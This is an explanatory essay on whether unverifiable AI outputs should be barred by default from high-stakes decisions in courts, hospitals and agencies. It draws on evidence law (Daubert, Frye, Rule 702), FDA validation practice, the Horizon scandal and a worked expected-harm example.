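# When unverifiable AI outputs should be barred from high-stakes decisions by default

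## What it means to bar an output until it is shown to be reliable

Under a default-exclusion rule, people making a certain kind of decision may not rely on an output until someone shows that it is reliable enough. An output can be anything a system gives a decision-maker, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or the summary of a file. People start using most tools without such proof, because the tools seem useful, and stop if they go wrong. Whether the stricter rule should apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, is an open question for courts, hospitals and public agencies.

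Three existing practices serve as models. In US federal courts, an expert may testify only if the side that calls the expert persuades the judge that the testimony rests on reliable methods. The Supreme Court gave judges this job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which replaced the *Frye* test of whether specialists generally accept a method.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that works as a medical device. Under its 2002 guidance, how much validation the software needs depends on its intended use and safety risk. Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software (which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care) from FDA device regulation when the clinician can review the basis of the advice.

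Operators of some hazardous installations, such as offshore oil platforms, must write a safety case before they start work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A regulator examines the argument and can reject it.

### Checking an output and validating a system

Verification means checking that one output is correct. Validation means showing with evidence that a system is reliable enough for a stated use, so that people may rely on its outputs without checking each one.

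Makers of medical devices have worked with a version of this distinction for decades. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) told inspectors that a manufacturer must validate a process, such as sterilisation, whenever later inspection and testing cannot fully verify its results. A factory cannot test a sealed syringe for sterility without opening and ruining it, so it has to show that its steriliser works every time within set limits. A change in the equipment is a reason to validate again. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reported similar advice from an FDA official, who said that validation is for outputs that nobody can fully inspect or test "without destruction or use", and that it becomes more likely as the risk to the patient rises.

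An output can have either kind of support, or both, or neither.

| | System validated for this use | System not validated for this use |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciders can check the output in time** | Software's reading of a retinal photograph, with an eye specialist at hand | A mathematical proof from an untested model, run through a proof checker |
| **Deciders cannot check the output in time** | A blood test for Alzheimer's plaques | A chatbot's forecast that a prisoner will reoffend |

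Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. A sign error later led it to retract three papers that had no such code. A reader can accept a proof that Lean has checked without relying on the model's track record, but a person still needs to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result at all.

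Checking also takes equipment. Anthropic's formal proof of the real Fermat theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the blog's author could not compile it until the company lent them a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Whether an output is checkable therefore depends on who is checking it, what resources they have, and how much time they have before the decision is due.

The blood test, which the FDA cleared in May 2025, measures two proteins and reports their ratio, which tracks amyloid plaques in the brain, a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor cannot tell from the ratio alone whether it is right. A brain scan would settle the matter, but the test exists largely to spare patients the scan. Confidence in the test comes from a study of 499 samples from cognitively impaired adults, which compared the results with scans or spinal fluid. Of the patients who tested positive,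 91.7 per cent had plaques, and of those who tested negative, 97.3 per cent had none. Fewer than 20 per cent of all patients got an indeterminate result. A doctor who knows these figures can plan for roughly one positive in twelve being wrong. The figures hold only for the intended use, meaning the task, users, population and setting for which someone claims reliability. This test is intended for patients aged 55 or over, with symptoms, in specialised care, whose doctors also consider other clinical information. Among people without symptoms, fewer would have plaques, so a larger share of the positives would be false.

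Software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be supported both by studies of its accuracy and by checks of individual results. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a study that found such software highly accurate when compared with ophthalmologists' readings. The disease leaves visible signs in the photograph, so a specialist who doubts a result can check the photograph herself. Mukundan and colleagues add that this evidence covers detection, and that using the software to decide on referral or treatment needs further validation.

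Suppose that a parole board gives a prisoner's file to a general-purpose chatbot and asks how likely the prisoner is to reoffend within two years. The chatbot returns "70 per cent" and a page of sensible-looking reasons. The board cannot check the figure, because the two years have not passed. Even afterwards, one case would prove little, since a prisoner with a 70 per cent risk of reoffending might not reoffend. Risk scores can be validated over a long run of forecasts, but a single score cannot really be verified. And if the board refuses release, nobody will learn what the prisoner would have done. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where employers see later performance mainly for the people they hired.

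An output is unverifiable when the people deciding cannot check it in time and nobody has established the system's reliability for that use. The chatbot's figure is unverifiable if nobody has measured how such forecasts turn out. Default-exclusion rules are meant for outputs of this kind.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, concerns two generative AI tools that the Home Office uses in every asylum decision. One of them summarises the claimant's case. A caseworker could verify the summary against the record, but the group found no quality assurance for the summaries. The Home Office's own experts had checked 0.3 per cent of those generated between April and July, though this figure would not count any caseworkers who reread the record themselves. Error rates in later samples were higher than in the Home Office's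 pilot. An unchecked summary is little better for the claimant than one that cannot be checked.

### Why frontier models raise the question

The blood test has one use, and a regulator can ask for a study of how well it works. A frontier model answers almost any question, in the same fluent prose whether or not anyone has tested it on questions of that kind. Its abilities in one field are weak evidence of its abilities in another. A model that proves new theorems may be good or bad at predicting who will reoffend, and the only way to find out is to test it on that task. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call part of this problem an "evaluation gap" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. In the passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they warn that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict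 how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Meanwhile, people are using such models for serious work. In a survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, more than 60 per cent of 112 responding federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30 per cent used AI for legal research. Because the possible uses are endless, most will always come before any testing.

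### The five parts of a default-exclusion rule

Such a rule must specify which decisions it covers, who bears the burden of proof, what they must show and to what standard, and who decides whether they have shown it. The burden falls on the proponent, the party that wants the output used. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the proponent has met it.

The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence, Rule 702* (2023) contains most of what such a bar involves. Before a qualified expert may testify, the party offering the testimony must persuade the judge that it "more likely than not" meets four conditions. A newer example comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces two memos, one under President Biden and one under President Trump, that set out practices federal agencies must have in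 place before they use AI. The current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), promotes adoption but requires agencies to stop any "high-impact" use that does not comply.

| Part | Rule 702 | OMB memo |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Findings of fact in federal courts that draw on expert testimony | Agency decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, where an AI output is a principal basis |
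| Proponent | The side offering the expert | The agency that wants to use the AI |
| What the proponent must show | The testimony will help, has enough facts behind it, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied | Testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and safeguards such as monitoring and appeals |
| Standard | More likely than not | No stated probability; an official signs to accept the risk |
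| Gatekeeper | The judge | Officials of the same agency |

The two differ most in the last row. A judge has no stake in whether the expert testifies, but under the memo, the agency that wants the tool also approves it.

What the proponent must show is easy to confuse with the standard of proof. Suppose one hospital requires an error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong, for a stated use and a stated kind of error) below 2 per cent, and accepts any evidence that makes this more likely than not, the standard lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. Another allows 10 per cent but requires near certainty that the true rate is no higher. The first hospital has the stricter target, but the second has the stricter standard of proof. A small trial with very good results might therefore satisfy the first and fail the second.

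The proponent also does not have to show that the output is correct. The committee notes to Rule 702 quote an appeals court's statement that the requirement of reliability "is lower than the merits standard of correctness". Two experts with reliable methods can contradict each other, and the jury may hear both.

Evidence of reliability has to match the claim that the decision rests on. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer whose system accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer reads a low score as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But accurate predictions of retention are not evidence about diligence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that links evidence and assumptions to a particular claim and its permitted uses. Institutional approval can hide the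 same mismatch if employees take it to mean that a tool has been validated. In New York's state courts, according to *From Process to Evidence*, the technology division's approval of an AI tool means that the tool is technologically safe to use, but does not include a finding that it suits any particular task.

### Other ways to treat an untested output

An institution can instead admit the output and let the decider weigh it. This happens wherever no rule applies, including some places where people might expect one. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no US evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the perpetrator. Weighing preserves whatever information an untested output may carry, and the interview or hunch that replaces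 the output may be untested too. But a decider who can't tell good outputs from bad can only guess how much weight to give them. The opposing lawyer can question a human witness, but Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writing for the committee of judges and lawyers that has studied the problem for three years, observed that nobody can cross-examine an AI process and that its unreliability may lie "buried in the program".

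The institution can instead admit the output with a warning, such as a line under the answer saying that AI makes mistakes, or a judge's instruction to the jury to be careful. Warnings are easy to add, but they don't tell the decider how often the system is wrong or in which cases, which is the information the decider most needs. A parole board that takes the warning seriously can only guess how far to adjust the 70 per cent up or down. If the board disregards the warning, it shows automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

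An outright ban goes further than default exclusion, because new evidence does not lift it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A vendor with an excellent validation study would still have to persuade legislators to change the law. Under a default-exclusion rule, the gatekeeper could admit the system on the basis of that study. But default exclusion can have the same effect as a ban, even though nobody voted for one, if the required study costs more than any proponent can pay or the outcome to test against never becomes known.

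### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes depend on the decision, so the same model can do low-stakes work, such as drafting a hospital's newsletter, and high-stakes work, such as suggesting a drug dose. The stakes are also separate from how likely the output is to be wrong. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish how well the evidence supports an inference from what happens if an institution relies on it. Default exclusion is for cases where the support is unknown and the consequences are grave.

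The stakes of a decision depend on how severe the possible harm is, such as death, injury, prison, or the loss of a home or an income. They also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment can restore it with arrears, though the family may have gone hungry in the meantime. A state that deports a refugee to the country she fled may have no way to undo it.

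Software changes how many people are exposed to the same error, and this deserves more attention than it usually gets. If 100 caseworkers each decide 50 claims and get 2 per cent of them wrong, they make about 100 bad decisions, scattered across claimants and kinds of mistake. A single model with the same error rate also makes about 100, but all of them might fall on speakers of one dialect that it misreads. A supervisor can notice scattered errors because they show up as disagreement between caseworkers, whereas a uniform error produces no disagreement to notice. Mass decisions in government already take this form. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) covers the mass termination of federal grants by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, whose staff had described using ChatGPT and keywords to make the cuts. The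 judge's reported criticism concerned the use of race, gender and other protected characteristics rather than the model's reliability.

Finally, a decision carries higher stakes when the person affected has little chance of appeal, since an appeal is often the only check on a decision once it is made. The Vought memo directs agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. But a right of appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to contest. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office still does not tell asylum claimants when it has used AI to summarise their case, so a claimant whose summary left out the decisive fact may never learn that there was a summary.

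## Deciding which way the default should run

An institution that doesn't know how reliable a system is risks either accepting bad outputs or excluding good ones. A hospital can rely on a bad model and harm the patients whom the model gets wrong, or it can shut out a good model and leave patients exposed to the mistakes its doctors already make. The default determines which risk the institution runs until someone finds out how good the system is.

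One way to choose is to compare expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Without validation, an institution should bar an output if relying on it has a higher expected harm than present practice. In symbols, it should bar the output if

E[m] × c > h × d

Here m is the share of decisions that would go wrong if people relied on the model, and h is the share that go wrong now. Nobody knows m before a test, so E[m] is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. The average harm of one wrong decision is c with the model and d without it. If c and d are equal, they cancel and only the error rates matter.

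### A hospital with an untested model

Consider an invented hospital, with invented numbers. Its emergency department sees 10,000 patients a year and has to decide which of them to keep in and which to send home. The doctors get 10 per cent of these decisions wrong, or 1,000 a year. A vendor offers a general-purpose model that reads each patient's notes and advises what to do. Nobody has tested the model on this task. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the doctors would follow its advice every time. (If they caught some of its mistakes, the model would do less damage than these figures suggest.)

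The hospital's advisers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is accurate and errs in 5 per cent of cases. They see a 30 per cent chance that it is poor and errs in 25 per cent, perhaps because it misreads the shorthand in the local notes. Its expected error rate is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 3.5% + 7.5% = 11%

That is worse than the doctors' 10 per cent, so the hospital should keep the model out, even though the model is probably better than the doctors. If the hospital asked only whether the model was more likely than not to beat the doctors, it would let the model in and cause 100 extra errors a year on average.

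Now suppose a test could reveal which kind of model the hospital has. If the model is accurate, the hospital uses it and errs in 5 per cent of cases. If it is poor, the doctors continue without it and err in 10 per cent. The expected error rate falls to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%, which is 350 fewer errors a year than the doctors make alone.

The answer changes if the advisers are a little more confident. With an 80 per cent chance that the model is accurate and a 20 per cent chance that it is poor, its expected error rate is 9 per cent. The hospital does better on average by using the model untested. Each month it waits leads to about 8 errors that using the model would have avoided.

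| Expected errors a year | 70% chance that the model is accurate | 80% chance that the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hospital uses the untested model | 1,100 | 900 |
| Hospital learns which model it has, then chooses | 650 | 600 |

The tipping point is a 75 per cent chance that the model is accurate. No adviser can reliably tell a 70 per cent hunch from an 80 per cent one, and the most confident people may be those selling the model. But the table also shows that guessing wrong adds only about 100 errors a year in either direction, while finding out whether the model is accurate would prevent at least three times as many. Even at 80 per cent, a six-month test would allow about 50 errors that using the model would have prevented. The hospital would make that up within two months of acting on the result, because a hospital that knows whether its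 model is accurate makes 25 fewer errors a month than one that uses the model without knowing.

The choice of default therefore depends largely on which one gets the model tested. Under exclusion, the vendor can't sell the model for this use until someone has tested it, so the vendor has a reason to pay for the test. Once the hospital is using the model, a test can only lose the vendor a customer. This is probably the best argument for exclusion in cases near the tipping point, but it fails if nobody will pay for the test, because the hospital then stays at 1,000 errors a year when it could have had 650 or 600.

 

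### Severe, irreversible and shared errors

Counting errors treats a needless night in hospital as equal to sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, the doctors keep in 8 who could have gone home and send home 2 who should have stayed. With the model, the expected figures are 4 and 5, so it makes fewer errors, 9 against 10. But if wrongly sending a patient home does ten times the harm of a needless stay, the doctors' errors do 28 units of harm (8 + 2 × 10) and the model's do 54 (4 + 5 × 10). The doctors do less harm whenever a wrongful discharge is more than one and a third times as bad as a needless stay. Weighting errors by severity can also favour a model. If the hospital had enough beds, a cautious model that kept in nearly everybody would make many errors but miss very few emergencies.

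The choice also depends on whether the hospital can undo a mistake and how soon it notices one. A poor model causes 125 extra errors a month. When the chance of an accurate model was 70 per cent, exclusion was the better choice. But if the hospital could recognise a poor model and switch it off within about nine months, using the model would be better than excluding it for a year, because an accurate model would prevent errors all year while a poor one would cause them only until it was switched off. This supports allowing a tool and monitoring it closely. The argument is stronger for a benefits office that can repay what it wrongly withheld than for an emergency department, where some of the patients wrongly sent home will die, and where the hospital may never hear about those who die at home or seek care elsewhere.

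The average number of errors is a poor guide when hospitals share the same errors. If every hospital in a region uses the same model and it is a poor one, patients wrongly sent home will come back to emergency departments that are all overloaded at once. Suppose that each error beyond 1,500 a year at our hospital therefore does double harm, so that a poor model's 2,500 errors count as 3,500. Even with an 80 per cent chance that the model is accurate, the expected harm is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 3,500 = 1,100, against 1,000 for the doctors, so excluding the model is again the better choice. If the hospitals had bought different models with unrelated faults, an overloaded hospital could have sent patients to its neighbours.

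### Present practice is often untested too

The example takes the doctors' 10 per cent error rate as known, but a real hospital might have no such figure. It lets doctors decide because they are qualified and always have decided, and neither fact measures how often they send home the wrong patient. An institution that requires proof of the model's accuracy but not of the doctors' may therefore be keeping the less accurate of the two. If the doctors' true error rate were 12 per cent, the model, with an expected rate of 11 per cent, would be the better choice, and the tipping point would fall from 75 to 65 per cent.

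Delay also harms people, but they are hard to identify. If a hospital spends a year waiting for a study, nobody can say which patients the model would have saved. But when a hospital approves a model that then misses a heart attack, the family can name the decision that led to the death. A gatekeeper who expects blame only for the tools she approves will therefore tend to wait too long.

Still, years of ordinary work put a rough limit on how bad doctors are, since a department that got half its decisions wrong would probably have noticed. We have no such limit for an untested model on a new task. Doctors' errors are also more scattered than a single model's. These are reasons to expect fewer disasters from present practice, but they don't show that it is better on average. To meet the objection, a fair rule must require comparing the model with the care patients would otherwise get, and measuring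 both. In a clinic with no doctor on duty, where the alternative is a guess or a long wait, even a mediocre model might pass.

### What Microsoft's diagnostic study adds

Evidence that models can outperform doctors has grown quickly. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which, as Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, explains, simulates a panel of clinical experts. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), gives the results:

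| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials for the hard cases. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that, in an earlier version of the test, MAI-DxO solved up to 85 per cent of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 physicians in that test worked without textbooks or colleagues, which are a normal part of medicine. The gap on hard cases was smaller in the 2026 study but still very large, so a lack of textbooks can't explain most of the earlier gap.

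The comparison is still with a generalist, but a generalist in a hospital can call a specialist about a baffling case. The right-hand side of the formula should therefore be the performance of the whole hospital.

Simulated cases have other limits. Cases are usually published because they are unusual and someone eventually found the answer, so they can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in a patient with only a minor illness. Simulated patients also don't forget their medication or leave before a scan, as real patients sometimes do. Nobody receives treatment, so the results can't show whether more patients would recover or what doctors would do with the advice.

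A buyer can learn little about one AI system from a result for another, and costs are an example. MAI-DxO chose tests with lower estimated costs than the physicians did, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026). In the same month, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarised a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. A hospital that read only about MAI-DxO and then bought a general-purpose chatbot could face unexpectedly high costs.

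Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study that came closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center included the records of real emergency patients. In one case, an OpenAI model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition, explained the patient's illness. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Using real records removes the worry about cases written up for a journal, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not show what would have happened if doctors had acted on the model's advice. The study also included only 76 of these patients, and a fault that affects one patient in a hundred has almost an even chance of not appearing in a sample that small.

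This evidence is relevant and might reasonably raise the estimate of the hypothetical hospital's advisers from 70 per cent to 80, but it does not validate a model for deciding whom to keep in hospital, which is a different task from naming a disease. The shift would matter under a rule based on expected harm but not under a strict rule of "no validation, no use". It is also a reason to start a local test at once, perhaps as a supervised trial, since even at 80 per cent the test would prevent an expected 300 errors a year.

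### The opposite default in the English courts

England and Wales have had the opposite default since 2000. Courts there apply a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the time, which the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it is not. The presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Law Commission, an advisory body on law reform, recommended repealing in 1997. Section 69 had kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Someone also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

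Horizon was the Post Office's accounting software for its branches. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office could prosecute the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. There were only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so the yearly rate rose at least sixfold. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024.

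In theory, a defendant could easily displace the presumption and shift the burden back to the prosecution by showing that the software might have malfunctioned. But this took evidence about the software, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the system. In a February 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti argued that a lone defendant can't inspect the software's inner workings, and that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* makes a similar point through the trial of Seema Misra, one of the sub-postmasters who could not rebut the presumption.

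Presuming that computers work is reasonable when faults are rare and the people they hurt can find them. Horizon's faults were hard for a sub-postmaster to find, and the same software ran in branches across the country. Each conviction also hid the problem further, because once a court had found that the sub-postmaster took the money, the shortfall no longer looked like a sign of a bug. The harm was largely irreversible, since quashing a conviction does not give back the years spent under it.

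It is harder to say how much of this the presumption caused. Horizon spread through the branches at about the time section 69 was repealed, so their effects cannot be separated in the conviction figures. The older rule also did not stop every bad case. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress who had just received the letter overturning her conviction, as Parallel Parliament records. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 still applied. The government has also said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. Default exclusion would not protect defendants if a prosecutor insisted that its software worked and the court accepted the assurance.

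### Where reform stands

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the government proposed that any change should cover evidence that software generates, including the outputs of AI, accounting programs and automated fraud detectors. The change would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readouts, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates its result. The government may have excluded them partly because courts handle so many driving cases. A broad rule would also burden prosecutors. The government warned that if Parliament revived section 69 as it stood, they might have to prove that a computer was working before they could use an email.

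Chakrabarti's amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have revived it anyway. She withdrew the amendment in February 2026 and brought back a redrafted version in March. By then the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that this would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. Baroness Kidron called the minister's approach a "quick fix". Parallel Parliament also reproduces both speeches.

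In response to the worry about cost, Arbuthnot said that criminal justice had not "ground to a halt" in France, Germany or India, which have stricter rules, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a parliamentary website. The minister had written to him that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. The comparison weakens the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, although a short list of rules does not show how thoroughly courts in those countries apply them.

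The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write the rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly, according to its minutes (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). It approved a narrower set of draft amendments, meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and business documents, and left ministers to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. They did not change the part on hearsay and left the presumption in place.

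## Placing the burden of proof: how courts treat expert and machine evidence

Under the English presumption, a defendant who doubts a computer has to find some reason to think it went wrong. American courts put the burden on the party that calls an expert witness, and over the past century they have used two tests to decide whether that party has met it. Judges devised both tests for human witnesses. A party can sometimes avoid them by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert, and a federal committee has been considering whether to stop this.

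### Two tests for expert witnesses

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court upheld the ruling because the technique had not yet gained "general acceptance" among specialists in its field. A judge who applies *Frye* relies on the relevant specialists' view of whether a technique works instead of deciding that independently.

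*Daubert* (1993) gave federal judges the harder job. Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts because specialists did not generally accept the way they had reanalysed earlier studies. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975, had displaced *Frye*, and that judges must examine an expert's reasoning themselves. It suggested that they consider:

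- whether anyone has tested the method;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied the new test and rejected the families' experts again.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert. The witness was an engineer who had inspected a burst tyre by eye and hand to work out why it failed. The Court also let judges choose which *Daubert* factors suit the case. A proponent therefore can't avoid scrutiny by describing an AI analysis as engineering or trade experience instead of science.

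When an expert had too little data or had applied a method badly, many judges still admitted the testimony and treated the flaw as a reason for jurors to give it less weight. Furman explains that this practice was one reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which put the preponderance standard into the rule's text. Under that standard, the proponent loses if the evidence for and against reliability is evenly balanced, or if there is none.

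This standard is looser than the one that suited the hospital in the earlier example. The hospital did better to keep the model out when its advisers saw a 70 per cent chance that it was accurate, but a judge who is 70 per cent sure that a method is reliable should find that the proponent has met the burden, however much harm a mistake would do. The difference is defensible because a jury hears other evidence and the opposing lawyer can challenge the expert, whereas the hospital's doctors were going to follow the model every time. But the judge has to base that 70 per cent on evidence, while the hospital's advisers were going on a hunch.

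Most states have adopted *Daubert* or a similar standard. A minority still apply a version of *Frye*, including California, New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, four of the six most populous states. These states' courts generally apply the test only to novel scientific techniques, so a judge may first have to decide whether an AI tool is one. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge held that courts should conduct a *Frye* hearing before admitting AI-generated evidence.

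The two tests could give opposite answers about the same output. Suppose a laboratory builds a model to identify the gun that fired a bullet, and three independent studies find it wrong in 1 per cent of comparisons, but few firearms examiners have used it yet. A federal judge could admit the result because of the error rate, while a judge applying *Frye* would probably have to exclude it until most examiners accepted the model. Now suppose the bullet is damaged, and nearly every examiner uses an older program that nobody has tested on damaged bullets. The judge applying *Frye* might admit that program's result, while the federal judge might exclude it.

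*Frye* is also poorly suited to frontier models. Specialists can take years to reach a consensus, but a developer may replace a model within months. The relevant specialists are not obvious either. Computer scientists might accept that a language model can summarise a psychiatric file while psychiatrists reject its forecasts of violence, so the ruling could depend on which group the judge consults.

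### When an expert relies on AI

An expert who uses an AI tool has to justify relying on it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discussed several examples in the papers for its May meeting. In *Weber*, a dispute over the management of a trust, one side's expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources, or explain how it worked. The court got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt into Copilot. When the court asked whether the calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot recommended that experts verify them. That reply is poor evidence either way, since a chatbot can produce the same caution whether or not its calculations are right. The court found nothing in the record to show that Copilot was reliable, in general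 or for this task, and did not trust the expert's figures.

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's use of two tools to calculate damages on eight patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated each patent's impact score. He understood the other, an AI-powered tool called IPLytics, but gave its inputs equal weight without explaining why any of them affected a patent's value. The court thought the number of inventors, for example, was a "dubious" guide to that value. So an expert who can explain a tool must also connect its output to the question in the case.

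Courts sometimes allow testimony from experts who have consulted a chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer concluded that a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, was defectively designed, and asked ChatGPT to confirm this after finishing his report. The court let him testify because his opinion rested on decades of experience and his own analysis. Like the expert in *Weber*, he used the chatbot as a check, but he could defend his conclusion without it.

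Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, takes these cases as evidence that judges can already apply Rule 702 to AI. He also thinks they expose an inconsistency. If a party must prove that a tool is reliable when an expert relies on it, he believes the party should have to prove the same thing when it offers the tool's output without an expert.

### The gap when no expert testifies

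Suppose the hospital adopts its untested model and follows its advice to send a patient home, and the patient dies. The family sues in federal court. If the hospital called an emergency physician to testify that the discharge was reasonable, it would have to satisfy Rule 702. It could instead call the clerk who typed in the patient's notes and ask her to read out the model's advice.

It isn't clear that any rule stops the clerk from reporting what appeared on the screen. One rule bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but the clerk offers no opinion of her own. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what other people said out of court, but the model isn't a person. The hospital might not need the clerk, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certificate.

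Prosecutors can use the same route. An officer might upload a photograph to facial recognition software, get a name, and tell the jury about the match without knowing how the program works or how often it is wrong. *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a case from the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, illustrates the danger. The plaintiff alleged that St Louis police had arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match. The software had searched a database made up mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had not been trained to use it. The court allowed him to sue the police department for failing to train them. The ruling was about the department's liability, so it doesn't show that courts are admitting such matches. Police rules on facial recognition, where they exist, limit what officers do and don't determine what a jury may hear.

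Rule 901 does not fill the gap, because it sets a lower bar than Rule 702. It deals with authenticity, meaning whether an item is what the proponent says it is. Under part (b)(9), a proponent can authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result", but needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate. A judge who thinks a face-matching program is probably inaccurate would exclude the match under Rule 702, but must let it through under Rule 901 if a reasonable juror could disagree.

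*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little Rule 901 can require. A woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother. The appeals court held that this was enough. Capra calls it exactly the kind of case that can arise when no stricter standard applies. The result seems reasonable for a mass-market tracker with a simple job. It would be harder to defend if an officer had tested a face-matching program only once, on a photograph of a colleague, and got the right name.

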